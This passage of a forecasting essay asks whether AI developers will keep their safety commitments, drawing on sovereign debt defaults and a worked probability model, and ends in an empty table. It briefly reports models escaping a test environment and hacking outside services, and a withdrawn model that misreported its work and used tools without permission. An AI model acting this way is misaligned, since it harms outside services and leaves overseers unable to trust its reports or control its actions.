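Anthropic argues more broadly that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because careless developers would then set the pace. This is right if the careful developer's safety research matters a lot and its presence doesn't speed up the others. Mowshowitz doubts the second condition, arguing that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also pushes its rivals to race.

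Williams and Freund report that their first reaction to the policy was "rather negative" but became more positive after they studied it. The loss of the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it was better for Anthropic to admit that it might not pause than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

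They also worry that publishing a report admitting high risk probably won't attract the public attention that breaking a promise to pause does. Some people no longer trust Anthropic's other commitments because it had let them believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was. Another worry is that the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks might now weaken theirs without offering the new reports in return. They are also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

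### A restructuring or a repudiation?

Anthropic used the word "restructure". Like a government that negotiates before it misses a payment, it acted before any model had required the safeguards it could not provide. It kept the protections already in force and replaced what it withdrew with reports and goals. Repudiating its commitment would have meant denying that it owed the public any such safeguards.

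A debt restructuring usually needs the creditors' consent, but the people Anthropic's pause commitment was meant to protect had no vote on changing it. The closest match in the history of debt may be the US government's decision in the 1930s to cancel the gold clauses in its bonds. The government kept paying bondholders but removed the clause that had become most valuable to them. Anthropic's change looks like what Ams and colleagues call a substantive default, in which creditors lose a lot without any breach of contract. Anthropic had always called its policy a living document, and it followed its own procedure when it made the change.

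In 2023, it would have been more useful to predict that Anthropic would rewrite its pause commitment before it came due than to ask whether Anthropic would break it. The commitment was gone by March 2026, but a forecaster who had asked that question would probably still have to answer no.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the same week, Anthropic refused to soften a different promise. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department but did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of February 27, 2026.

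Amodei refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March and said the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case. For the time being, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

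The refusal is stronger evidence about Anthropic than any of its published policies, because a company that kept its commitments only when it was easy would probably have given in. The refusal also had benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days, and in November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). But Amodei couldn't have been sure in February that the dispute would turn out so well.

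Anthropic kept its limits on military use because they were clear, applied immediately, and could be kept whatever OpenAI did. It dropped its pause commitment because the commitment depended on unclear tests, and Anthropic believed that being the only developer to keep it might do more harm than good. One company's decisions in a single week are too little evidence for a general rule, but developers are probably more likely to keep promises that don't depend on their rivals' help.

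### OpenAI's halted training and withdrawn model

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a new model it was developing, and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model with critical ability can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

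Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also introduced new monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

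*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time the company had halted any AI development over safety. It also reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the critical threshold. OpenAI kept that promise only in part, since some Astra training continued under the new security rules, but it did not use the exception for careless rivals that it had added in 2025.

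The restraint was expensive, though some accounts exaggerate the expense. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* treats the monitoring as permanently taking up a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI estimates the monitoring at about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, which is only part of the company's total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for OpenAI. The delay to its research may have cost more, but OpenAI gave no figure.

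OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. The added testing had slowed the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated critical for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI restricted its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

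Later that month, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes went ahead with tasks or used outside tools without the user's permission. By canceling the release, OpenAI gave up improvements over earlier models in writing and in finishing difficult work alone.

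The loss was smaller than it might seem, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and businesses have little use for an assistant that lies about its work. The cancellation was probably in OpenAI's commercial interest to some degree. It would have been more informative to a forecaster if the model had worked well for customers but endangered outsiders.

### The September agreement and embedded evaluators

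In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed the slowdown that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed in general terms on September 12. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that he feared a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The endorsements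 therefore showed that the companies wanted a slower pace, but they didn't oblige any company to slow down.

Altman had discussed a joint pause with his staff shortly before. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 monthly plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training, since it can use the freed computing power to serve customers.

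Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators quickly. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements make it harder for either company to fake a slowdown, though they do not by themselves slow either one down.

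### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced a further delay of at least six weeks, which moved the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay.

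Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

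Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy probably would not have required this delay, because a lead of a few months is unlikely to trigger the appendix and there is no strong evidence that every rival has contained the risks. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause until its safeguards were good enough, but in November it chose a similar delay without being required to. The written policy was a poor guide to the company's behavior both before and after the promise was withdrawn.

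### Real cost or cheap signal?

Another, more cynical explanation for this restraint is that companies may be making small sacrifices so that legislators will not impose larger ones. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*).

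The timing gives this reading some support. Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI halted some of its work in August (Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)). Fifteen state attorneys general have since ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic's delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office. But the summer's incidents prompted both the political pressure and the pauses, so the two would have coincided even if the companies had cared only about safety.

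The policies the companies ask for are better evidence of whether they want to avoid regulation. A company that hoped to avoid it would favor voluntary standards, or a weak federal law that overrode stricter state ones. Amodei wants mandatory testing and rules that allow the training or release of models to be blocked if their safety has not kept up. He also wants states to remain free to go further, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Such rules could still favor Anthropic over smaller rivals, but they would restrict Anthropic too. OpenAI's position is less clear. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people, which could be strict or loose depending on the details.

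Each act of restraint also had some benefit for the company.

| Act of restraint | Main cost to the company | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Government business, and a threat to other sales | Popularity with customers |
| OpenAI halts some training | Delayed research and more computing for monitoring | Less chance of another hacking scandal |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-6.1 Astra | A better product in October | No dishonest assistant to explain to customers |
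| Both companies admit evaluators | Possible embarrassing reports | More credible safety claims |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks in a close race | Better protection against theft of the model |

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest to explain as a signal that risked little, because it angered the government that would write any regulation. The six-week delay is easier to doubt. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The METR staff inside Anthropic might also notice it, if their access covers training schedules.

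Even a genuine delay may do little for the public. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week delay in training as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of that time. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals continue theirs.

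Six weeks can matter a great deal to a company's market position while hardly changing when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous level, so the estimate does not show that the delay did Anthropic little harm. The delay does fall far short of what Amodei wants. In September he wrote that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. At three days each, it would take more than 120 such delays to gain one year. A forecaster can reasonably raise the probability that Anthropic will accept losses for safety and still leave the expected date of dangerous AI almost unchanged.

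## How well politics has helped to predict defaults

Political motives explain many defaults after the fact. If they also help predict defaults, a model that includes political information should make better forecasts than one that uses only economic data. There are still too few AI decisions to run this test on, but researchers have run versions of it on debt.

### How often governments default

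Borensztein and Panizza count 85 defaults in 149 countries between 1975 and 2000, or 2.2 percent of 3,874 country-years. Tomz and Wright's much longer record gives almost the same rate. The risk for a country not already in default was somewhat higher, because the 3,874 country-years include years when a country was in default and could hardly default again.

Defaults also cluster in time. Only six began between 1941 and 1970, while more than 70 followed Mexico's suspension of payments in August 1982. A forecaster who used the 2.2 percent average every year would have been much too high in 1955 and much too low in 1983.

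### Domestic politics against three other explanations

Eberhardt (2021), *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, combines four explanations of default in one statistical model: reputation, punishment through trade, domestic politics, and spillovers from other countries. The data cover 141 crises in 102 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2015. Eberhardt measures domestic politics by how democratic a country is and how long its regime has lasted.

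Researchers usually score such models by their AUROC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen crisis than to a randomly chosen non-crisis. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Eberhardt's model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Economic data and all four explanations | 0.83 |
| Without domestic politics | 0.82 |
| Without punishment | 0.82 |
| Without reputation | 0.79 |
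| Without spillovers | 0.78 |

Domestic politics therefore adds about 0.01. This small gain is statistically significant in one test (p = 0.04), but the two political measures are not significant in another (p = 0.58). Eberhardt calls the effect of domestic politics "fragile". In some versions of the model, more democratic countries were slightly more likely to default.

The scores probably overstate how well all five models predict, because Eberhardt tested them on the same crises used to fit them. The labels are also imprecise. "Reputation" means a country's record of past defaults, which partly reflects its politics. "Spillovers" include other countries' average inflation and foreign reserves, which could reflect anything that affects many countries at once.

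The result for reputation is also odd, because a country was less likely to default, compared with its own average, after it had spent more of its history in default. Eberhardt reads this as a sign that a bad reputation disciplines governments. But part of the result may be automatic, since a country's record is always cleanest just before its first default.

### Political-risk ratings and foreign relations

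A country's level of democracy changes slowly, so it is a poor guide to when the country will default. Political-risk ratings change more often. *Is political risk a threat to sovereign debt sustainability?* (Ajovalasit, Consiglio and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly ratings of 46 countries from 1999 to 2021. Experts score each country from 0 to 100 on twelve subjects, including government stability, corruption and conflict. A ten-point drop in a country's rating was associated with interest rates about 1.1 percentage points higher and economic growth 2 percentage points lower.

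A ten-point drop is unusual, since the typical country's rating had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. A 3.3-point drop would go with only about 0.35 percentage points of extra interest. The ratings also cover "socioeconomic conditions", so they are not purely political.

Ajovalasit and colleagues found that adding the ratings made forecasts of Italy's debt from 2014 to 2019 more accurate, in a test on data not used to fit the model. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one country over six years, and Italy did not default. The study shows that political risk can make debt harder to sustain, but not that it helps predict which countries will default.

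Silva-Buston, Valenzuela and Zer (2024) tried to predict default in *The Geoeconomics of International Political Relations and Sovereign Defaults*. Their index rises when a country has fewer military conflicts and more alliances, diplomatic missions, and memberships in international organizations. Their main analysis covers 48 countries from 1890 to 2014. The default rate was 14 percent for countries with high scores and 19 percent for those with low scores.

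These rates are far above 2.2 percent, almost certainly because they count every year a country spent in default. In the same paper, even the countries that defaulted most often began a new default in only about 4 percent of years. Continuing defaults are easier to predict than new ones.

A model using the foreign-relations index had an AUROC of 0.844. Models that replaced the index with government debt, domestic political competition or inflation scored between 0.848 and 0.859, and a model with all four scored 0.885. All of these models also took account of the region and the period. Four very different predictors gave nearly the same score, which suggests that much of the models' predictive accuracy came from region and period.

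Silva-Buston and colleagues also predicted defaults one year ahead using only earlier data. The index did about as well as government debt and better than inflation or domestic political competition. It scored between 16 and 26 percent on a measure where 0 means no predictive value and 100 percent is perfect. Foreign relations may be more useful to forecasters than the type of regime, though the test has the same problem with continuing defaults.

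### Warning models tested on later years

The most demanding test of this kind is in *Predicting Fiscal Crises*, an IMF paper (Hellwig, 2021). Hellwig built models from only the data available up to a given year, used them to predict which countries would enter a crisis in the next two years, and repeated this for every year from 2001 to 2015. The crises include defaults, but also very high inflation, large rescue loans, and the loss of investors' confidence.

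Hellwig compared the models with a rule of thumb based only on how often crises have happened, both in the country itself and across all countries. One of the models was a random forest, which averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each built from a random part of the data.

| AUROC on later years | Advanced and emerging economies | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb based on past crises | 0.744 | 0.695 |
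| Standard statistical model, 10 predictors | 0.714 | 0.620 |
| Random forest, 748 predictors | 0.802 | 0.705 |

The standard model did worse than the rule of thumb, although its ten predictors included a democracy score as well as debt, growth and foreign reserves. The random forest clearly beat the rule in richer countries but barely beat it in poor ones. De Marchi and Moro also found that machine learning beat a standard model in *Forecasting fiscal crises in emerging markets and low-income countries*.

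Hellwig's results show why a model's score on the data used to build it deserves little trust. A single decision tree scored 0.82 on that data and 0.69 on later years. The standard model was also overconfident. When Hellwig sorted the richer-country cases into fifths by the model's predicted risk, the middle fifth had fewer crises than the second-safest fifth.

Hellwig did not test the random forest without its political variables, so the study doesn't show exactly how much they added. It does rank all 748 predictors. The quality of a country's bureaucracy came between 4th and 17th in all four methods Hellwig compared. Control of corruption came 29th and 32nd in the two methods based on decision trees. No measure of democracy reached the top 30 in any method. Income per person and past crises generally ranked above all of these.

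A good bureaucracy may prevent crises by collecting taxes and keeping track of debts, which has more to do with a government's ability to pay than its willingness. Hellwig also cautions that the rankings identify warning signs, not causes.

Political news helps more in forecasting prices than defaults. *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk* (2025) tested forecasts of the next day's price of insurance against default. Adding news-based indicators of geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty reduced the typical error by 5 to 9 percent in simple models and by 15 to 19 percent in more flexible ones. Those gains are useful to a trader, but forecasting tomorrow's insurance price is very different from forecasting a default next year.

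### How rating agencies judge willingness to pay

Credit-rating agencies try to judge directly whether a government is willing to pay. S&P scores a country's political institutions as well as its economy and finances. It marks down a government that has left debts to other governments unpaid, or whose politicians publicly question whether the country should honor debts from an earlier government. Fitch includes World Bank governance scores in its rating model, where they have more weight than any other input, and also counts the years since the last default. At both agencies, a committee makes the final decision and can depart from the scores.

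A few economic figures can still predict much of the difference in countries' credit ratings. Borensztein and Panizza cite a study of about 50 countries in which eight variables, including past default, explained more than 90 percent of the differences in ratings. Income per person alone explained 80 percent. In Borensztein and Panizza's own data, a default since 1970 lowered a country's rating by 1.7 steps on a 20-step scale.

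*Modelling Sovereign Credit Ratings* (Overes and van der Wel, 2021) found that the quality of regulation and income per person were the most important predictors in its two best models. The better model correctly predicted 68 percent of ratings. Rich countries usually have good regulators, so it is hard to know whether the agencies are responding to regulation or to income. These studies also predict the agencies' opinions rather than defaults, and those opinions can be wrong. In October 2009, S&P still rated Greece A−, well above speculative grade.

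### What prices implied before three defaults

Bond prices combine the views of many investors who lose money if they are wrong. A forecaster can roughly estimate the yearly chance of default by dividing the extra interest a country pays over a safe borrower by the share of their money lenders expect to lose in a default. If a country pays 6 percentage points extra and lenders expect to lose 60 percent, the implied chance of default is about 10 percent a year. The table assumes a 60 percent loss for every country.

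| Country and date | Time before default | Extra interest, in points | Implied chance of default per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, end of 2000 | 12 months | About 8 | 13% |
| Ecuador, end of 2007 | 12 months | About 6 | 10% |
| Greece, early October 2009 | 29 months | About 1.3 | 2% |
| Greece, end of 2010 | 14 months | About 9.5 | 16% |

The true probabilities were probably lower than these, because investors also demand extra interest for taking a risk. Even so, about a year before default, prices implied a risk several times the base rate in all three countries. Two and a half years before its default, Greece looked like an average country. Later that October, its new government revealed that the budget deficit was about twice as large as previously reported.

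Prices gave a much stronger signal close to default, but by then a forecaster could have learned as much from the newspapers. By late November 2001, Argentina was paying more than 30 percentage points of extra interest. In September 2011, the price of insurance on Greek debt implied a 98 percent chance of default within five years.

Bond prices reflect both political and economic risks without separating them, and investors can misjudge a politician. In September 2002, the extra interest investors demanded on Brazil's debt reached about 24 percentage points, largely because they feared that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was leading the presidential polls, would stop paying it. He won, and Brazil paid in full. In February 2007, before Ecuador actually defaulted, Correa's new government threatened to delay an interest payment but then made it on time.

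### Why most warnings are false alarms

A model that catches 70 percent of defaults and wrongly flags 10 percent of other cases would have an AUROC of at least 0.80, about as good as Hellwig's random forest. At the 2.2 percent base rate, 1,000 country-years include 22 defaults and 978 other cases. The model would flag about 15 of the defaults and about 98 of the other cases, so only about 14 percent of its 113 warnings would be right.

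The warnings are still useful, because they raise the estimated chance of default from 2.2 to 14 percent. Without a warning, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. But a forecaster who treated each warning as a prediction of default would be wrong six times out of seven.

Cutting false alarms helps more than catching extra defaults. If the model caught 80 percent of defaults instead of 70, about 15 percent of its warnings would be right. If it still caught 70 percent but wrongly flagged 5 percent of other cases instead of 10, 24 percent of its warnings would be right.

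The same model looks much better when the event it predicts is more common.

| What the study counts | Base rate | Share of warnings that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a default (Borensztein and Panizza) | 2.2% | 14% |
| The start of a default or a very large IMF loan (Eberhardt) | 6% | 31% |
| Any fiscal crisis starting within two years (Hellwig) | 16% | 57% |
| Probably every year in default (Silva-Buston and colleagues) | 17% | 59% |

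A claim that a model's warnings are usually right therefore means little without the base rate.

Official lenders face the same problem. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some countries default with fairly low debt while others carry high debt with little trouble, so the IMF's debt analyses raise false alarms. World Bank (2024) slides describe a model that estimates the probability of debt distress in poor countries and gives a warning when that probability passes a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more crises but also flags more countries that would have paid.

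The IMF and World Bank's framework for poor countries puts more weight on avoiding missed crises than on avoiding false alarms. Finance for Development Lab's *The Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2024) argues that this can leave those countries with less room to invest than a more balanced framework would. Some false alarms may be successes, because a warning can lead a government or its lenders to prevent the crisis.

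### How much politics adds

Adding domestic politics improves the predictions only slightly. In Eberhardt's comparison, the AUROC improved by 0.01. In the example above, an improvement of that size would let the model catch 72 percent of defaults instead of 70 with the same number of false alarms, and about 14 percent of warnings would still be correct. If the whole improvement were used to reduce false alarms instead, about 16 percent of warnings would be correct.

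Of the political measures, bureaucratic quality has the best support as a predictor of defaults, since it ranked high under every method in tests covering 188 countries. A country's foreign relations may also help predict defaults, but the evidence is weaker. How democratic a country is adds little. A country's record of past crises is more useful than any of these, though that record reflects the country's economy as well as its politics.

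Even the best models leave a lot unexplained. Hellwig's random forest ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order in richer countries, and three in ten in poor ones. Some of this error may be unavoidable, because if lenders can panic, as in Cole and Kehoe's model, a forecaster may be able to tell that a country is vulnerable but not when lenders will panic.

These results probably understate how much politics matters. A leader who borrows heavily to win an election raises the country's debt and runs down its reserves, so a model that includes debt and reserves already captures part of the political effect. For the same reason, a forecaster with good economic data gains less from adding political scores.

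The scores also describe whole countries, while the theories of private stakes and domestic conflict are about particular people at particular times. A forecaster could not have learned from a democracy score that Correa had campaigned against paying Ecuador's debt, or that earlier governments had done the borrowing. None of these studies tests whether such details improve forecasts across many countries. Brazil in 2002 is a reason for caution, because investors had a specific political reason to expect a default there and were wrong.

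## Forecasting an AI safety decision, with a worked example

AI developers' safety policies are only a few years old, so nobody can look up how often developers break them. A forecaster can still build an estimate from the situation of the people who decide, using the explanations that researchers have tested on debt:

1. Name the person or body that decides.
2. List what they personally stand to gain or lose.
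3. Judge whether they are behind, or soon will be.
4. Ask what they expect their rivals to do.
5. Find out who can block them.
6. Add the chance of an outcome that nobody chose.

The group making a decision can change during a crisis. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, the fictional US company OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is working against it. A whistleblower leaks the warning, the government demands a say, and a joint committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so a forecaster who had studied only the chief executive could easily have been wrong.

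Market prices sometimes reveal private stakes. Parekh (2026) cites a Reuters report in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its training delay, after falling below their offering price the week before. Other news may have moved the price, but a forecaster who assumed that shareholders punish delay should lower their estimate of the pressure on Amodei.

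Almost every leading developer is now behind or could fall behind within weeks. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its US competitors, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real lead at 0 to 2 months.

Executives' statements about their rivals are weak evidence of what the executives expect, because anyone who wants to release a model early has a reason to call the competition reckless. A company changing its release date after a rival's announcement is stronger evidence.

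The board, large investors, staff who threaten to leave, and governments can all block a release. According to Orrery's *The market moved*, bettors on the site Polymarket in July 2026 put the chance that the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model that year at 31 percent. They had traded only about $10,000 on the question, so the figure is rough. Anyone who could block a release must also learn of the problem in time. A board that learns of a missing safeguard after the release can punish the chief executive but can't prevent the release.

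Some early deployments happen without a decision by the developer's leaders. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. A forecast based on the motives of OpenAI's leaders would have missed the test.

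### The worked forecast

Suppose we want to forecast whether a particular developer will, within 12 months, deploy a model before the safeguards its own policy requires are ready. This can happen deliberately only if the developer has a model it wants to release and the safeguards are late. In that conflict, the developer either waits or overrides its policy. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Cost-benefit forecast | Political forecast |
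|---|---|---|
| Chance of a conflict | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that pressure on the decision-maker is high | Not considered | 0.4 |
| Chance of override under high pressure | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Chance of override under low pressure | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Average chance of override | 0.05 | 0.188 |
| Deliberate early deployment | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Unintended early deployment | Not considered | 3% |
| Total | 2.5% | 12.1% |

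The cost-benefit forecaster thinks an early release would cost the company more than it earned, and allows a 5 percent chance that the company sees it differently. The political forecaster uses the first five steps to estimate the chance of high pressure and how the decision-maker would respond to it. The average chance of override is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.188, and half of that is 9.4 percent. The total is slightly less than 9.4 percent plus 3 percent because both kinds of early deployment could happen in the same year.

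The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a conflict | 0.2 | 6.6% | 0.8 | 17.6% |
| Override under high pressure | 0.15 | 8.2% | 0.6 | 17.0% |
| Chance of high pressure | 0.2 | 9.5% | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| Unintended deployment | 0.01 | 10.3% | 0.08 | 16.6% |
| Override under low pressure | 0.02 | 10.4% | 0.15 | 14.2% |
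| All five together | | 1.9% | | 42.2% |

Any single change leaves the forecast between 6 and 18 percent, but all of them together can move it to almost any value a reasonable person might choose. Over these ranges, the chance of a conflict affects the forecast most, and forecasters may neglect it because it has little to do with anyone's motives.

For a leading developer at the end of 2026, 0.5 is probably too low. Axios reported on November 24 that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their most advanced internal models were too powerful to release safely, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Faster development also creates more opportunities for conflict, and one group estimates that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,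 group says*, 2026). A developer that faced two conflicts in a year would have about a one-in-three chance of overriding its policy at least once, compared with 19 percent for one conflict.

The forecast should use the chance that pressure is high when a conflict arises. This may be greater than the chance on an ordinary day, because a close race makes it more likely both that safeguards will be late and that the chief executive will feel unable to wait. If pressure is high in 60 percent of conflicts instead of 40 percent, the total rises to 14.7 percent.

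Past restraint should lower the forecast, but not by much. Suppose a developer is under the same pressure in every conflict, and the forecaster has seen it hold back twice. The chance that it is under high pressure falls from 40 to 25 percent, and the overall forecast falls from 12.1 to 10.1 percent. Even a developer under high pressure would have had a 42 percent chance of holding back both times. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's record mixed, because it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

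### Which forecast would score better

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

| | Forecast of 2.5% | Forecast of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if there is no early deployment | 0.0006 | 0.0144 |
| Score if there is one | 0.9506 | 0.7744 |

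The higher forecast scores about 0.014 worse than the lower one in a quiet year and about 0.176 better in a year when a developer deploys early. It therefore scores better overall if there is at least one early deployment for every 12 quiet years. In general, the forecast closer to the true frequency scores better, so the cutoff is halfway between the two forecasts, at about 7 percent.

This comparison is a little unfair to the cost-benefit forecaster, who could also have allowed for accidents. Adding the same 3 percent raises that forecast to 5.4 percent and the cutoff to about 9 percent, so the political inputs improve the forecast only if developers deploy early in more than about 9 percent of cases.

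It would take a long time to learn which forecast is more accurate. If the true frequency of early deployment were 12 percent, ten independent questions of this kind would still produce no early deployments 28 percent of the time, and the cost-benefit forecast would look better. If the true frequency were 2.5 percent, they would produce at least one 22 percent of the time, and the political forecast would look better. Real questions are also not independent, because developers watch one another and one incident can change how they all behave.

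### How wording changes the answer

The 12 percent applies to the safeguards that the policy required on the day the question opened. A developer can avoid a violation by rewriting its policy before it binds, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Suppose the developer in the example rewrites its policy first in two out of three cases where it decides to go ahead. The forecast then depends heavily on whether the question refers to the original policy or the one in force when the developer acts.

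| What the developer must do for the answer to be yes | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Deploy without the safeguards that its policy required when the question opened | 12% |
| Violate the policy in force on the day of deployment | 6% |
| Weaken any part of its policy | About 80%, at Anthropic's past rate |

The last figure is based on the four times Anthropic loosened part of its policy in the 29 months to February 2026. If such changes came at random at that rate, there would be about an 80% chance of at least one in any given year. The future rate may be lower, because some of the changes were small and a policy with fewer firm promises leaves less to weaken.

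A careful question should therefore link to a saved copy of the policy and define "put into use". People could reasonably disagree about whether that includes a release to a few trusted testers, as with GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities. They could disagree even more about use inside the company, where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

Someone also has to judge whether a safeguard was ready. *Long list of AI questions* suggests leaving such matters to a "resolution council", a panel that makes a subjective decision. Kalshi, a US betting exchange, asks a staff member with good judgment to decide, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The same article describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. Its rules covered any event that prevented him from fulfilling his duties, which, read literally and against common sense, might include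 half an hour in a broken elevator.

Definitions of companies cause similar problems. *Long list of AI questions* counts a lab as leading if, within the last two years, it has done a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at the time. Under that definition, a pause by a fairly small company could settle a question that most readers would think was about OpenAI or Google.

### What forecasters have predicted so far

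Many public forecasts about AI restraint concern pauses. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause training by the end of 2024 because of a dangerous capability (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023). It resolved No for all three. Metaculus (2024) followed with a broader question about whether any of the three would announce a pause in all its training runs above a certain size. Users of Manifold, a play-money site, bet on the same event in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* describes a looser question that Kalshi opened in December 2024, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gives a later price for it. On October 10, 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing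 AI training this month* (2026) covered a bet on Anthropic alone.

| Event | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
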